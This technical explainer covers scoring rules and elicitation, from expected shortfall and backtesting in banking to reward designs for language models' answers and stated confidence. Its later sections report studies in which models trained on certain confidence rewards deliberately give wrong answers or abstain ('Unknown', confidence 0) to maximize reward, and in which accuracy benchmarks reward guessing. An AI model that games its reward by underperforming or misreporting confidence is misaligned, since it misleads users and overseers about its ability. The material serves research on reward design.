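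No reward elicits expected shortfall alone, because its level sets are not convex. Suppose shortfall is the average cost over the worst half of outcomes. A model that is certain the cost will be 5 should report a shortfall of 5. So should a model that gives probability 0.75 to a cost of 1 and 0.25 to a cost of 9, since its worst half is split equally between 9 and 1. An even mixture of the two beliefs gives probability 0.375 to 1, 0.5 to 5 and 0.125 to 9. The worst half of the mixture has probability 0.125 on 9 and 0.375 on 5, so its shortfall is 6.

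The shortfall is also the smallest value, over all choices of a, of

a + E[max(Y − a, 0)]/(1 − α).

This expression equals the expected pinball loss divided by 1 − α, plus the mean outcome, so its minimum is at the α-quantile. For the repair at α = 0.5, it is 7.6 at a = 1, 7.2 at a = 3 and 8 at a = 5.

Expected shortfall is thus the lowest expected value of the loss a + max(y − a, 0)/(1 − α). By the theorem on Bayes risks, a reward can elicit it together with the quantile. For positive costs, one suitable loss for a quantile a and a shortfall r is

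log r + [a + max(y − a, 0)/(1 − α)]/r − 1.

| Reported quantile | Reported shortfall | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.2 (both honest) | 1.974 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.049 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.023 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 2.030 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 2.363 |

Fissler and Ziegel describe essentially all the losses that elicit the quantile and expected shortfall together when the quantile is unique. None of them is the sum of one loss for the quantile and another for the shortfall. A reward can also elicit a weighted average of expected shortfalls at several levels below 1 if the model also reports the quantile at each of those levels. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (Fissler, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that other features of the worst cases, such as their expectile, can also be elicited together with the quantile.

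*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) points out that for continuous distributions, shortfall, the mean of the outcomes above a quantile, is elicitable once the quantile is fixed. But suppose we elicit the quantile first, then use the model's answer to determine which outcomes count toward a second reward for the mean. The model can then avoid the second reward's penalty by reporting a quantile so high that no outcome exceeds it.

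### The dispute over testing

Banks and regulators backtest risk figures by checking them against later losses. In 2012 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision was considering replacing value at risk with expected shortfall in its rules for banks. Gneiting's proof that expected shortfall is not elicitable raised the question of whether anyone could backtest it.

In *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Szekely (2014) proposed three tests that do not assume a particular model of the losses. They reported that these tests were more powerful than the standard test for value at risk. They also argued that elicitability matters for choosing between models but not for testing one, and is therefore "almost irrelevant for choosing a regulatory risk standard".

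Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, agreed that a regulator can test a single model without elicitability, but replied that regulators also need to compare models. A bank whose model fails the test has to fall back on a standard method, which could be worse. They therefore proposed scoring the bank's model and the standard method with a loss for the quantile and the shortfall, then testing whether the difference in average loss is larger than chance would explain. The regulator can put the burden of proof on the bank by requiring it to show that its model is better, or can reject the model only if it is demonstrably worse.

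Their simulation shows why comparison matters. Each day's return was normally distributed with variance 1 around a mean that varied from day to day. A well-informed forecaster knew the mean for the day, while a crude one knew only the long-run distribution of returns. When the bank used the well-informed forecasts, a traditional test of expected shortfall gave it the best rating in 93.6% of 10,000 trials, and the comparative test did so in 87.2%. When the bank used the crude forecasts and the standard method used the well-informed ones, the traditional tests still tended to accept the bank's model, because the crude forecasts were correct given what the forecaster knew. Only a comparison could show that better forecasts were available.

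Acerbi and Szekely later gave a formal definition under which expected shortfall is not backtestable, in *General properties of backtestable statistics* (2017). They require a test function that depends only on the reported statistic and the outcome, and whose expected value is zero when the report is correct. Their result doesn't rule out tests that also use the quantile. If the reported quantile a is right, the average of a + max(y − a, 0)/(1 − α) over many days should match the average reported shortfall. If the quantile is wrong, the expected value of this expression can only be too high, so a correct shortfall will look too low. In the repair example, a reported quantile of 1 would make the correct shortfall of 7.2 look 0.4 too low.

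### Coherent risk measures

Critics of value at risk object that it does not reflect the size of the losses beyond it and that it can penalize diversification. Suppose two machines fail independently, each with a 4% chance of needing a repair that costs 10. The value at risk of each machine at the 95% level is 0. The chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, so the value at risk of the pair is 10. A company could therefore report a total risk of 0 by having each department report on one machine and adding the results.

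A risk measure is *coherent* if it meets four conditions, stated here for costs:

- If one cost is never lower than another, its risk is at least as high.
- The risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks.
- Multiplying a cost by a positive number multiplies its risk by the same number.
- Adding a fixed amount to a cost adds that amount to its risk.

Value at risk violates the second condition, but expected shortfall meets all four. At the 95% level, expected shortfall is 8 for each machine and 10.32 for the pair.

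Ziegel (2013) proves in *Coherence and elicitability* that, among risk measures that depend only on the probability distribution, expectiles with τ of at least 0.5 are the only coherent ones that are elicitable alone. These expectiles include the mean.

The proof starts with beliefs that have only two possible costs. A coherent measure of such a belief is a weighted average of the two costs, and the weight on the higher cost can exceed its probability. Ziegel shows that if the measure has convex level sets, the odds of the higher cost implied by these weights must be a fixed multiple of its actual odds, whatever the probabilities are. For an expectile, this multiple is τ/(1 − τ). With τ = 0.9, for example, a 10% chance of a cost of 10 and a 90% chance of no cost have odds of 1 to 9, which become even odds, so the expectile is 5. The rest of the proof shows that this rule for two costs determines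 the measure for all beliefs.

The theorem limits a regulator only if the bank reports a single number. Ziegel left open whether a reward could elicit value at risk and expected shortfall together, and Fissler and Ziegel later proved that it can. A regulator can therefore use expected shortfall, a coherent measure that is not an expectile, and still compare forecasts, provided that banks also report value at risk.

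### Why scores cannot assess the extreme tail

Value at risk and expected shortfall concern a fixed share of cases, such as the worst 1%. For disasters, we may also want to know the largest possible loss, or how quickly the probability of ever larger losses falls toward zero. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no reward elicits either of these features.

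These features share one property: the value for a mixture of two beliefs is the larger of the two beliefs' values. If one belief has a worst possible loss of 10 and another has one of 1,000, any mixture of them has a worst possible loss of 1,000, even if the second belief has a weight of one in a billion. This is the same kind of jump that rules out the shortest interval, and the same argument shows that no reward elicits such a feature.

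Asking for more numbers doesn't help. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, no finite list of numbers determines such a feature if a reward can elicit each number separately and each changes continuously as beliefs are mixed.

A strictly proper scoring rule for the whole distribution does make the honest report the best one, including its extreme tail. But the advantage over a report with a completely different tail can be as small as you like. Let G be the true belief and F a belief with a much worse tail, and let M be their mixture with weight λ on F. Write S(r; p) for the expected loss of reporting r under the belief p. Because the rule is proper, M is the best report when the belief is M, so

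(1 − λ)S(M; G) + λS(M; F) ≤ (1 − λ)S(G; G) + λS(G; F).

Under the belief F, reporting M can't do better than reporting F, so S(M; F) is at least S(F; F). Substituting this and rearranging gives

S(M; G) − S(G; G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [S(G; F) − S(F; F)].

The left side is the expected penalty for reporting M instead of the truth. If the expected losses are finite, the last bracket is a fixed number, so the penalty shrinks to zero with λ. But M has the same extreme tail as F however small λ is. A model that believes the cost cannot exceed 10 may therefore incur almost no penalty for reporting a worst possible cost of 1,000.

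This holds for every proper scoring rule with finite expected losses, including those that give extra weight to the tail. A designer can avoid the problem by asking about a specific point in the tail, such as the probability that the loss exceeds a stated amount or the 0.999-quantile. Brehmer and Strokorb note that high quantiles and expected shortfall, which are less extreme features of the tail, have better elicitation properties.

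### Scoring only the disasters

After a disaster, people naturally ask who predicted it. Scoring forecasts only in the cases where disaster struck rewards exaggeration. Suppose a model that reports probability p receives a reward of −(1 − p)² if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Its best report is then p = 1, whatever it believes.

The same happens with forecasts of amounts. An honest forecaster always predicts the mean repair cost, 4.3, and an alarmist always predicts 10. Among the repairs that cost 10, the honest forecaster has a squared error of 32.5 and the alarmist has none. Over all repairs, the honest forecaster's average squared error is 14.6 and the alarmist's is 47.1. Selecting cases by outcome is an extreme form of the weighting described earlier. Here it elicits the mean cost of the expensive repairs, which is 10.

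Evaluators can emphasize the tail without this distortion if they keep all the cases. For example, a weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score counts only thresholds above a chosen level. If it counts thresholds from 3 to 10, the honest distribution for the repair has an expected loss of 1.47. Reporting certainty that the cost will be 10 has an expected loss of 4.9, and reporting certainty that it will be at most 3 has one of 2.1. The weighted score is proper, but it gives the model no incentive to report honest probabilities for thresholds below the chosen level.

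### How weak the incentives are for rare events

Even when a reward elicits the probability of a disaster, the incentive to report it accurately can be tiny. The table shows the expected penalty for misreporting the probability of an event when the true probability is 0.001.

| Reported probability | Quadratic penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | Infinite |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
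| 0.001 (honest) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |

The quadratic reward penalizes a tenfold understatement of the risk slightly less than a report of 0.501 for an event with probability 0.5. A model trained on both kinds of question therefore gains more by correcting the trivial error than the serious one. The logarithmic reward penalizes the understatement about 700 times as heavily as the trivial error. The quadratic reward also penalizes a tenfold overstatement 100 times as heavily as a tenfold understatement, compared with about five times for the logarithmic reward. If a model is unsure which way it is wrong, the quadratic reward makes it much safer to err on the low side.

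The logarithmic reward's advantage is smaller once noise is taken into account. Almost all the evidence against a report of 0.0001 comes from the rare cases in which the event happens, and those cases make either reward vary a great deal. For the honest report's average advantage to reach twice its standard error, the quadratic reward needs about 20,000 independent questions of this kind, with roughly 20 occurrences of the event, and the logarithmic reward needs about 11,000, with roughly 11 occurrences.

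A designer can strengthen the incentive by asking more questions about rare events or by multiplying the reward on those questions. Honest reports remain optimal as long as the designer chooses the questions and multipliers without using the outcomes. If the designer instead builds a training set with equal numbers of disasters and non-disasters, and the model can't tell them apart beforehand, the best report on every question is 0.5, even if disasters happen in only one case in a thousand.

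## Rewards for an answer and the confidence in it

Many questions people ask language models have a right answer that a grader can check. The simplest reward for such a question is the exact-match reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a technician asks which part of a machine has failed, and the model assigns probability 0.6 to the pump and 0.4 to the valve. The exact-match reward elicits the most likely answer, here "the pump", but not its probability, because a model that assigned 0.99 to the pump would give the same answer.

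### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that abstaining is then never optimal. Abstaining always scores 0. If the question has finitely many possible answers and one of them is right, at least one has a positive probability under the model's belief, and giving that answer has a positive expected score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice test, where a guess might be right but a blank scores nothing. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday still scores 1/365 on average by naming a random date. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

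The effect on rankings can be large. The table shows how two OpenAI models did on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 points |

In the first test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Deducting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Its lower accuracy in the first test therefore came from abstaining instead of guessing, not from having less knowledge.

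Developers use such scores to choose models and training methods. Kalai and colleagues argue that this keeps models guessing, even though methods for reducing guessing exist, because a method that makes a model abstain when it is unsure usually lowers its accuracy. Of the ten popular evaluations they reviewed, only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it may still score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

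The proof shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of actual models' guessing it causes. The same paper traces some false answers to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. For example, a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's bound implies that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

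### Paying for abstention

The classic remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's best answer is right with probability p, giving it has an expected reward of

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below t, so the model should answer in the first case and abstain in the second. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point and "the pump" scores 0.2 on average, so the model should answer. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points and "the pump" scores −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain.

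A designer can create the same incentive by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. Subtracting t from all three rewards and dividing by 1 − t gives the first version. Kalai and colleagues use the second version in their prompts because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, answering gives a higher expected score only when you are more than 75% sure.

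The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring rule in the question so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. They concede that such tests are less realistic because real users rarely state a threshold.

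They tried the idea in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple method for reducing false answers. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. When the prompt did not mention scoring, the method lowered the accuracy of all four models. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%, although its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones rose from 0.43 to 0.52. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method raised every model's score at every penalty. In the test without a penalty, the method picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

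The same experiment shows that a model may not respond optimally to a reward described in its prompt. Without the method, all four models scored below zero when they lost 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Confidence in an answer the model chooses

An abstention reward reveals only whether the probability of the best answer is above or below one threshold. A designer who wants the probability itself can choose an event, such as "the pump has failed", and use the quadratic reward, which elicits the probability of any fixed event.

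The question "how likely is your best answer to be right?" fails Osband's test if the model reports only the number. A model that assigns probability 0.6 to the pump and 0.4 to the valve should report 0.6, and so should a model with those probabilities swapped, but a model whose belief is an even mixture of the two should report 0.5.

A reward can't elicit even a yes-or-no report of confidence on its own. If the question is "are you more than 55% sure of your best answer?", the correct report is "yes" under the first two beliefs but "no" under their mixture. Abstention rewards avoid this problem because a model that doesn't abstain also has to say which part it thinks has failed. The beliefs that make "the pump" the best response form a convex set, as do those that make "the valve" best and those that make abstaining best.

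The solution is to ask for both the answer and the confidence. All beliefs that call for the report "the pump, 0.6" give the pump a probability of 0.6, so every mixture of them does too. A designer still needs a reward that elicits the pair, and the obvious candidate doesn't. Suppose the model gives an answer and a confidence c, and the reward is −(c − x)², where x is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

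−(c − p)² − p(1 − p).

Honest confidence is optimal for any given answer, but the model also chooses the answer, which determines p. The last term is zero for an answer that is certainly wrong. In the machine example, answering "the pump" with confidence 0.6 has an expected reward of −0.24, while naming a part the machine doesn't have, with confidence 0, earns 0, the highest possible reward. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on this reward give up answering.

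Even if the model must choose from a list of parts, it may choose badly. If its probabilities are 0.5 for the pump, 0.3 for the valve and 0.2 for the motor, the report with the highest expected reward is "the motor, 0.2", because 0.2 is furthest from 0.5. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

### Correctness minus squared error

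Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a reward for being right. Their reward, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), is

x − (c − x)².

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The reward follows from the Bayes risk theorem of Frongillo and Kash, by which one reward can elicit a feature together with its lowest expected loss. With a loss L of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, these are the most likely answer and the chance that it is wrong. Call the model's report of that chance r. The theorem's loss is H(r) + h(r)(L − r), where H is the integral of h. Choosing h(r) = 2(1 − r) gives H(r) = 2r − r², so the loss is

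2r − r² + 2(1 − r)(L − r) = r² + 2L(1 − r).

The loss is r² for a right answer and r² + 2 − 2r, or 1 + (1 − r)², for a wrong one. Writing the report as a confidence, c = 1 − r, and subtracting the loss from 1 gives the RLCR reward, which is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

We can also check the result directly. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

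2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)².

The second term makes c = p the best confidence for any answer. The expected reward is then p², so the model does best by giving the answer with the highest p. The table shows this for the machine.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Expected RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|
| The pump | 0.6 (honest) | 0.36 |
| The pump | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| The valve | 0.4 (honest) | 0.16 |
| A part the machine doesn't have | 0 (honest) | 0 |

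The probability p can also describe doubt about a mathematical problem, whose answer is already determined. Damani and colleagues note that a model's written answer is either right or wrong, but the model can still be uncertain which if it has limited information or computing power.

### When a wrong answer pays

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. Honest confidence is still optimal for any given answer if the designer doubles the squared error or replaces it with the logarithmic score, which adds log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one. The table shows the expected reward of an honest report when the model's best answer is right with probability p.

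| p | Squared error alone | Correctness and squared error (RLCR) | Correctness and twice the squared error | Correctness and logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row shows what a model earns by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating confidence 0. A model can do this on almost every open-ended question, so the reward favors an honest attempt only if that attempt earns more than 0. Under RLCR, it does whenever p is positive.

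If the reward subtracts twice the squared error, an honest attempt has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p, which is positive only if p is above 0.5. If it subtracts k times the squared error, for k above 1, the threshold is 1 − 1/k. With the logarithmic score, the expected reward is p minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Tan and colleagues calculate that this is positive only if p is above about 0.648. A model that is 60% sure of the pump should therefore answer the technician under the doubled squared error but give up under the logarithmic score.

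These failures affect only hard questions. Tan and colleagues warn that this can make them difficult to notice, because average accuracy may rise during training while the model learns to answer some questions wrongly on purpose.

The logarithmic version also has a lower threshold, at 0.269. The expected reward of an honest report falls as p rises from 0 to 0.269 and increases after that. If the best answer's probability is below 0.269, a slightly less likely answer with honest confidence has a higher expected reward. Between 0.269 and 0.648, a slightly less likely answer has a lower expected reward, but an answer that is certainly wrong still has a higher expected reward than the best answer. For twice the squared error, the two thresholds are 0.25 and 0.5.

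The problem disappears if the question has two possible answers and the model must choose one. The less likely answer then has probability 1 − p, and the squared-error and logarithmic parts of the expected reward are the same for both answers. Only the reward for correctness differs, so the more likely answer earns 2p − 1 more under all three combined rewards. A combination that works on yes-or-no questions can therefore fail on open-ended ones.

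A larger reward for correctness can also help. Let S(c, x) be the loss that a strictly proper scoring rule assigns to confidence c, and let λ be the reward for a right answer. Damani and colleagues prove that the model always does best by giving its likeliest answer if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

The left side is the extra loss for being right instead of wrong at confidence p. For squared error it is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite λ is enough. But if the model cannot state a confidence below 1%, the difference is at most log 99, and a correctness reward of λ = 4.6 is enough.

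Damani and colleagues say the scoring rule must be bounded, but their inequality limits the difference in only one direction. A rule can therefore penalize confident mistakes without limit and still meet the condition.

### Rewards that never pay for a wrong answer

Tan and colleagues describe all the smooth rewards that avoid this problem. Let a right answer with confidence c earn f(c) and a wrong one earn g(c). They call a reward *non-hackable* if honest confidence is optimal and the expected reward of an honest report never falls as the probability of being right rises. (They also require f never to fall and g never to rise as c grows, but this follows from the first condition.)

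The second condition is needed because a model can make itself less accurate. If its best answer is right with probability 0.6, it can give that answer half the time and nonsense the other half, and state a confidence of 0.3 throughout. That confidence is honest, since 30% of its answers are right. If an honest report of 0.3 had a higher expected reward than an honest report of 0.6, the model would gain by giving nonsense half the time.

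A reward is non-hackable exactly when there is some function v(c), never negative, such that

f′(c) = (1 − c)v(c) and g′(c) = −c v(c),

and f is at least as large as g when c approaches zero. If v is positive everywhere, any misstatement of confidence lowers the expected reward, and any increase in the chance of being right raises it.

The earlier recipe for rewards produces these same two slopes for the probability of an event, with v as the weight. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward has slope (p − c)v(c) in c, so honestly reporting c = p maximizes it. For the same reason, if the model can state only whole percentages, its best report is one of the two nearest to p.

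As p changes, the expected reward of an honest report, p f(p) + (1 − p)g(p), changes at the rate f(p) − g(p), the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. The accompanying change in c doesn't affect this rate, because the slope in c is zero at the honest report. The difference f(p) − g(p) has slope v(p), which is never negative, so if it starts at zero or above, it stays there as p rises.

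A designer who already has a strictly proper scoring rule therefore needs to check only that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence. RLCR just passes, because both rewards approach 0, but three other rewards fail. With squared error alone, a right answer at confidence 0 earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Correctness minus twice the squared error gives the same values. With the logarithmic score, the reward for a right answer falls to minus infinity.

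The difference f(c) − g(c) is the function h from the Bayes risk theorem, evaluated at r = 1 − c. For RLCR, it is 2c, or 2(1 − r). The theorem assumes that h is positive and decreasing, and the characterization shows that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, apart from borderline cases. The failed rewards are those for which h is negative when the chance of error is high, so the model then gains by increasing that chance.

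### Averaging over thresholds

A reward for confidence and a reward for abstaining both address the guessing problem. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the reward for confidence is an average of rewards for abstaining.

Suppose a model's users have different thresholds, and the model doesn't know which user it is serving. It gives an answer and a confidence c. A user with threshold t sees the answer if c is at least t and "I don't know" otherwise. Each user applies the abstention reward for their own threshold: 1 for a right answer, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The designer gives each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t) and adds up the results. Only thresholds from 0 to c contribute, so a right answer earns

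∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

and a wrong one earns

−∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c².

This is exactly the RLCR reward. Wu and colleagues do the calculation slightly differently. They first rescale the abstention reward to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention, and then weight all thresholds equally. The rescaling multiplies each reward by 2(1 − t) and adds 2t − 1, and this added term averages to zero over all thresholds.

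RLCR has both desired properties because of this average. When c = p, every user sees the answer exactly when seeing it has a positive expected reward, so honest confidence is optimal for every threshold. A user with threshold t then contributes (p − t)/(1 − t) if p is above t and 0 otherwise. This amount never falls as p rises, so the model can't gain by making its answer worse. Other weights on the thresholds also preserve both properties, as long as they are nonnegative and the total weight up to each confidence below 1 is finite.

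Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every non-hackable reward is a weighted sum of abstention rewards plus a constant that is at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones. The weight on threshold t is f′(t), the rate at which the reward for a right answer rises with confidence. The table shows the rewards that three sets of weights produce.

| Weight on threshold t | Reward for a right answer | Reward for a wrong answer |
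|---|---|---|
| 2(1 − t) | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² |
| 1 | c | c + log(1 − c) |
| 1/t, for thresholds above ε | log(c/ε) | log((1 − c)/(1 − ε)) |

The logarithmic score (third row) goes wrong because it puts a weight of 1/t on each threshold t, which makes the total weight infinite if the thresholds extend down to zero. Cutting them off at a small positive ε makes the total finite and gives the logarithmic score plus a reward for correctness. For ε = 0.01, the added reward is log 99, or about 4.6, the same amount that the condition from Damani and colleagues requires. Wu and colleagues use a rescaled version of the combined reward and also cap the confidence at 1 − ε, so that a confident mistake has a finite penalty.

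The second row is an example of a reward that has an unlimited penalty for confident mistakes but still never rewards a wrong answer. It differs from RLCR mainly in how it treats overconfidence. Suppose the model's answer is right with probability 0.6. Under RLCR, stating 0.99 or 0.21 lowers the expected reward by 0.15, because each is 0.39 away from 0.6. Under the second reward, stating 0.99 lowers it by 1.09, while stating 0.21 lowers it by only 0.12, so a model that is unsure of its chances does better to state too low a confidence than too high a one.

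In general, the penalty for stating c instead of p is the integral of v(s)|s − p| over the confidences s between c and p. If v increases with confidence, the penalty for overstating is larger than the penalty for understating by the same amount. If v decreases, it is smaller. Tan and colleagues construct families of non-hackable rewards of both kinds, for designers who expect a model to still overstate or understate its confidence somewhat when training ends.

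A designer may want the model to abstain below a threshold t and state its confidence above it. Tan and colleagues suggest subtracting the constant f(t) from the reward for a right answer and g(t) from the reward for a wrong one. With RLCR, this makes the expected reward of an honest report (p − t)², which rises with p only above t. But a certainly wrong answer with confidence 0 then gets t², so an honest attempt gets more only if p is above 2t. With t = 0.3, the model would deliberately answer wrongly whenever its best answer has a probability below 0.6. A simpler method is to keep the RLCR reward and give t² for an explicit abstention. An honest answer gets p² on average, so the model should answer if p is above t and abstain if it is below.

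## Language models trained on confidence rewards

The RLCR reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, has the correct optimum in theory. To test whether training reaches it, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They made some questions uncertain by removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs. The model reasoned in writing, answered, analyzed its own uncertainty and stated a confidence. A comparison model was rewarded only for right answers and stated a confidence only in the final test.

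The table reports the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, one sorts the answers into ten groups by stated confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
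| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37. On the other datasets, it got 46% wrong and had a calibration error of 0.46. A model that claimed to be certain of every answer would also have a calibration error equal to its error rate.

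A model that gave 62% confidence for every HotpotQA answer would also have almost no calibration error, but its average squared error would be 0.235. The RLCR model's was 0.21, so its confidence carried some information about which answers were right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, it gave the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When Damani and colleagues had the model answer each question several times and weighted each answer by its stated confidence, they got higher accuracy than with a simple majority vote.

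Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the written analysis of uncertainty. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Prompting the correctness-only model to write such an analysis lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar but weaker result. Calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost no change in accuracy, but a separate confidence model did equally well there.

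### Giving up on hard questions

Tan and colleagues tested the rewards that, in theory, can encourage a model to give a deliberately wrong answer. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct after training with each reward. The first three columns use a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, and the last uses the easiest third of the problems in DeepMath-103K, a mathematics dataset.

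| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Squared error or logarithmic score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |

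Models trained only on confidence stopped answering, as the theory predicts, and gave responses such as "Unknown" with confidence 0. Adding a reward for correctness to the logarithmic score did not prevent this. The model lost about two thirds of its accuracy on easy questions and nine tenths on hard ones. Doubling the squared error did less damage, which fits its lower threshold for an honest attempt (0.5, compared with 0.648).

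A developer could easily miss the problem, because on the original HotpotQA, with all paragraphs present, the logarithmic version reached 64.7% accuracy, only a point below correctness-only training. Tan and colleagues also tested a logarithmic score about five times smaller, which gives the model an incentive to give up only when the answer's probability is below 1/203. With that score, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training on every dataset.

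The collapse on DeepMath goes further than the theory predicts, since the model should still have attempted the problems it could probably solve. Perhaps a model that has learned to give up on most problems no longer makes the attempts that would earn the higher reward on the rest.

Not every non-hackable reward preserved accuracy. One gives c for a right answer at confidence c and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. The model trained on it scored 33.1% on the easy DeepMath problems, twenty points below correctness-only training, although it did almost as well as the others elsewhere. A milder reward of the same type, which also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, lowered accuracy by about four points.

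The theory compares rewards for honest reports, but a model starts training overconfident. If it reports 99% confidence in answers that are right 40% of the time, this reward averages −1.77, while giving up scores 0. Under RLCR, the same attempts average −0.19. Until the model learns to report its confidence honestly, this reward therefore encourages giving up much more strongly than RLCR does, which may explain the loss.

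### The same optimum with different biases

In practice, the shape of a strictly proper reward affects which errors remain after training, although all such rewards would produce the same confidence if training always reached the optimum. When a model claims 99% confidence instead of 60% in an answer that is right with probability 0.6, this lowers its average reward by 0.15 under RLCR and by 1.09 under the reward with an unlimited penalty for confident mistakes. The reduction is 0.015 under another non-hackable reward, which Tan and colleagues designed to tolerate overconfidence.

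Tan and colleagues trained three small models with eight rewards, ranging from correctness only to the unlimited penalty. Average confidence relative to accuracy tended to fall along this range. On Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems, correctness-only training left the most overconfidence, and the most tolerant reward left slightly less. RLCR and the unlimited penalty both produced well-calibrated confidence. The trend did not hold for Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, where many answers were marked wrong because of their format.

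### One threshold or all of them

Wu and colleagues at ByteDance Seed first tried to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. Each prompt included a randomly chosen threshold and the matching penalty for a wrong answer.

In the paper's preliminary experiments, the model learned to refuse more often, but its refusals barely depended on the stated threshold. It refused even when the threshold was zero and a wrong answer carried no penalty. The paper attributes this to the noise that the changing thresholds add to training.

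Asking the model for a confidence and averaging the reward over all thresholds, which gives the RLCR reward, worked much better. The models were tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems, and scored with a smoothed version of calibration error.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer given higher confidence than wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 36.1% | 0.56 | 79% |
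| Qwen3-4B, reward averaged over thresholds | 39.5% | 0.18 | 90% |
| GPT-5, prompted for confidence | 68.0% | 0.16 | 71% |

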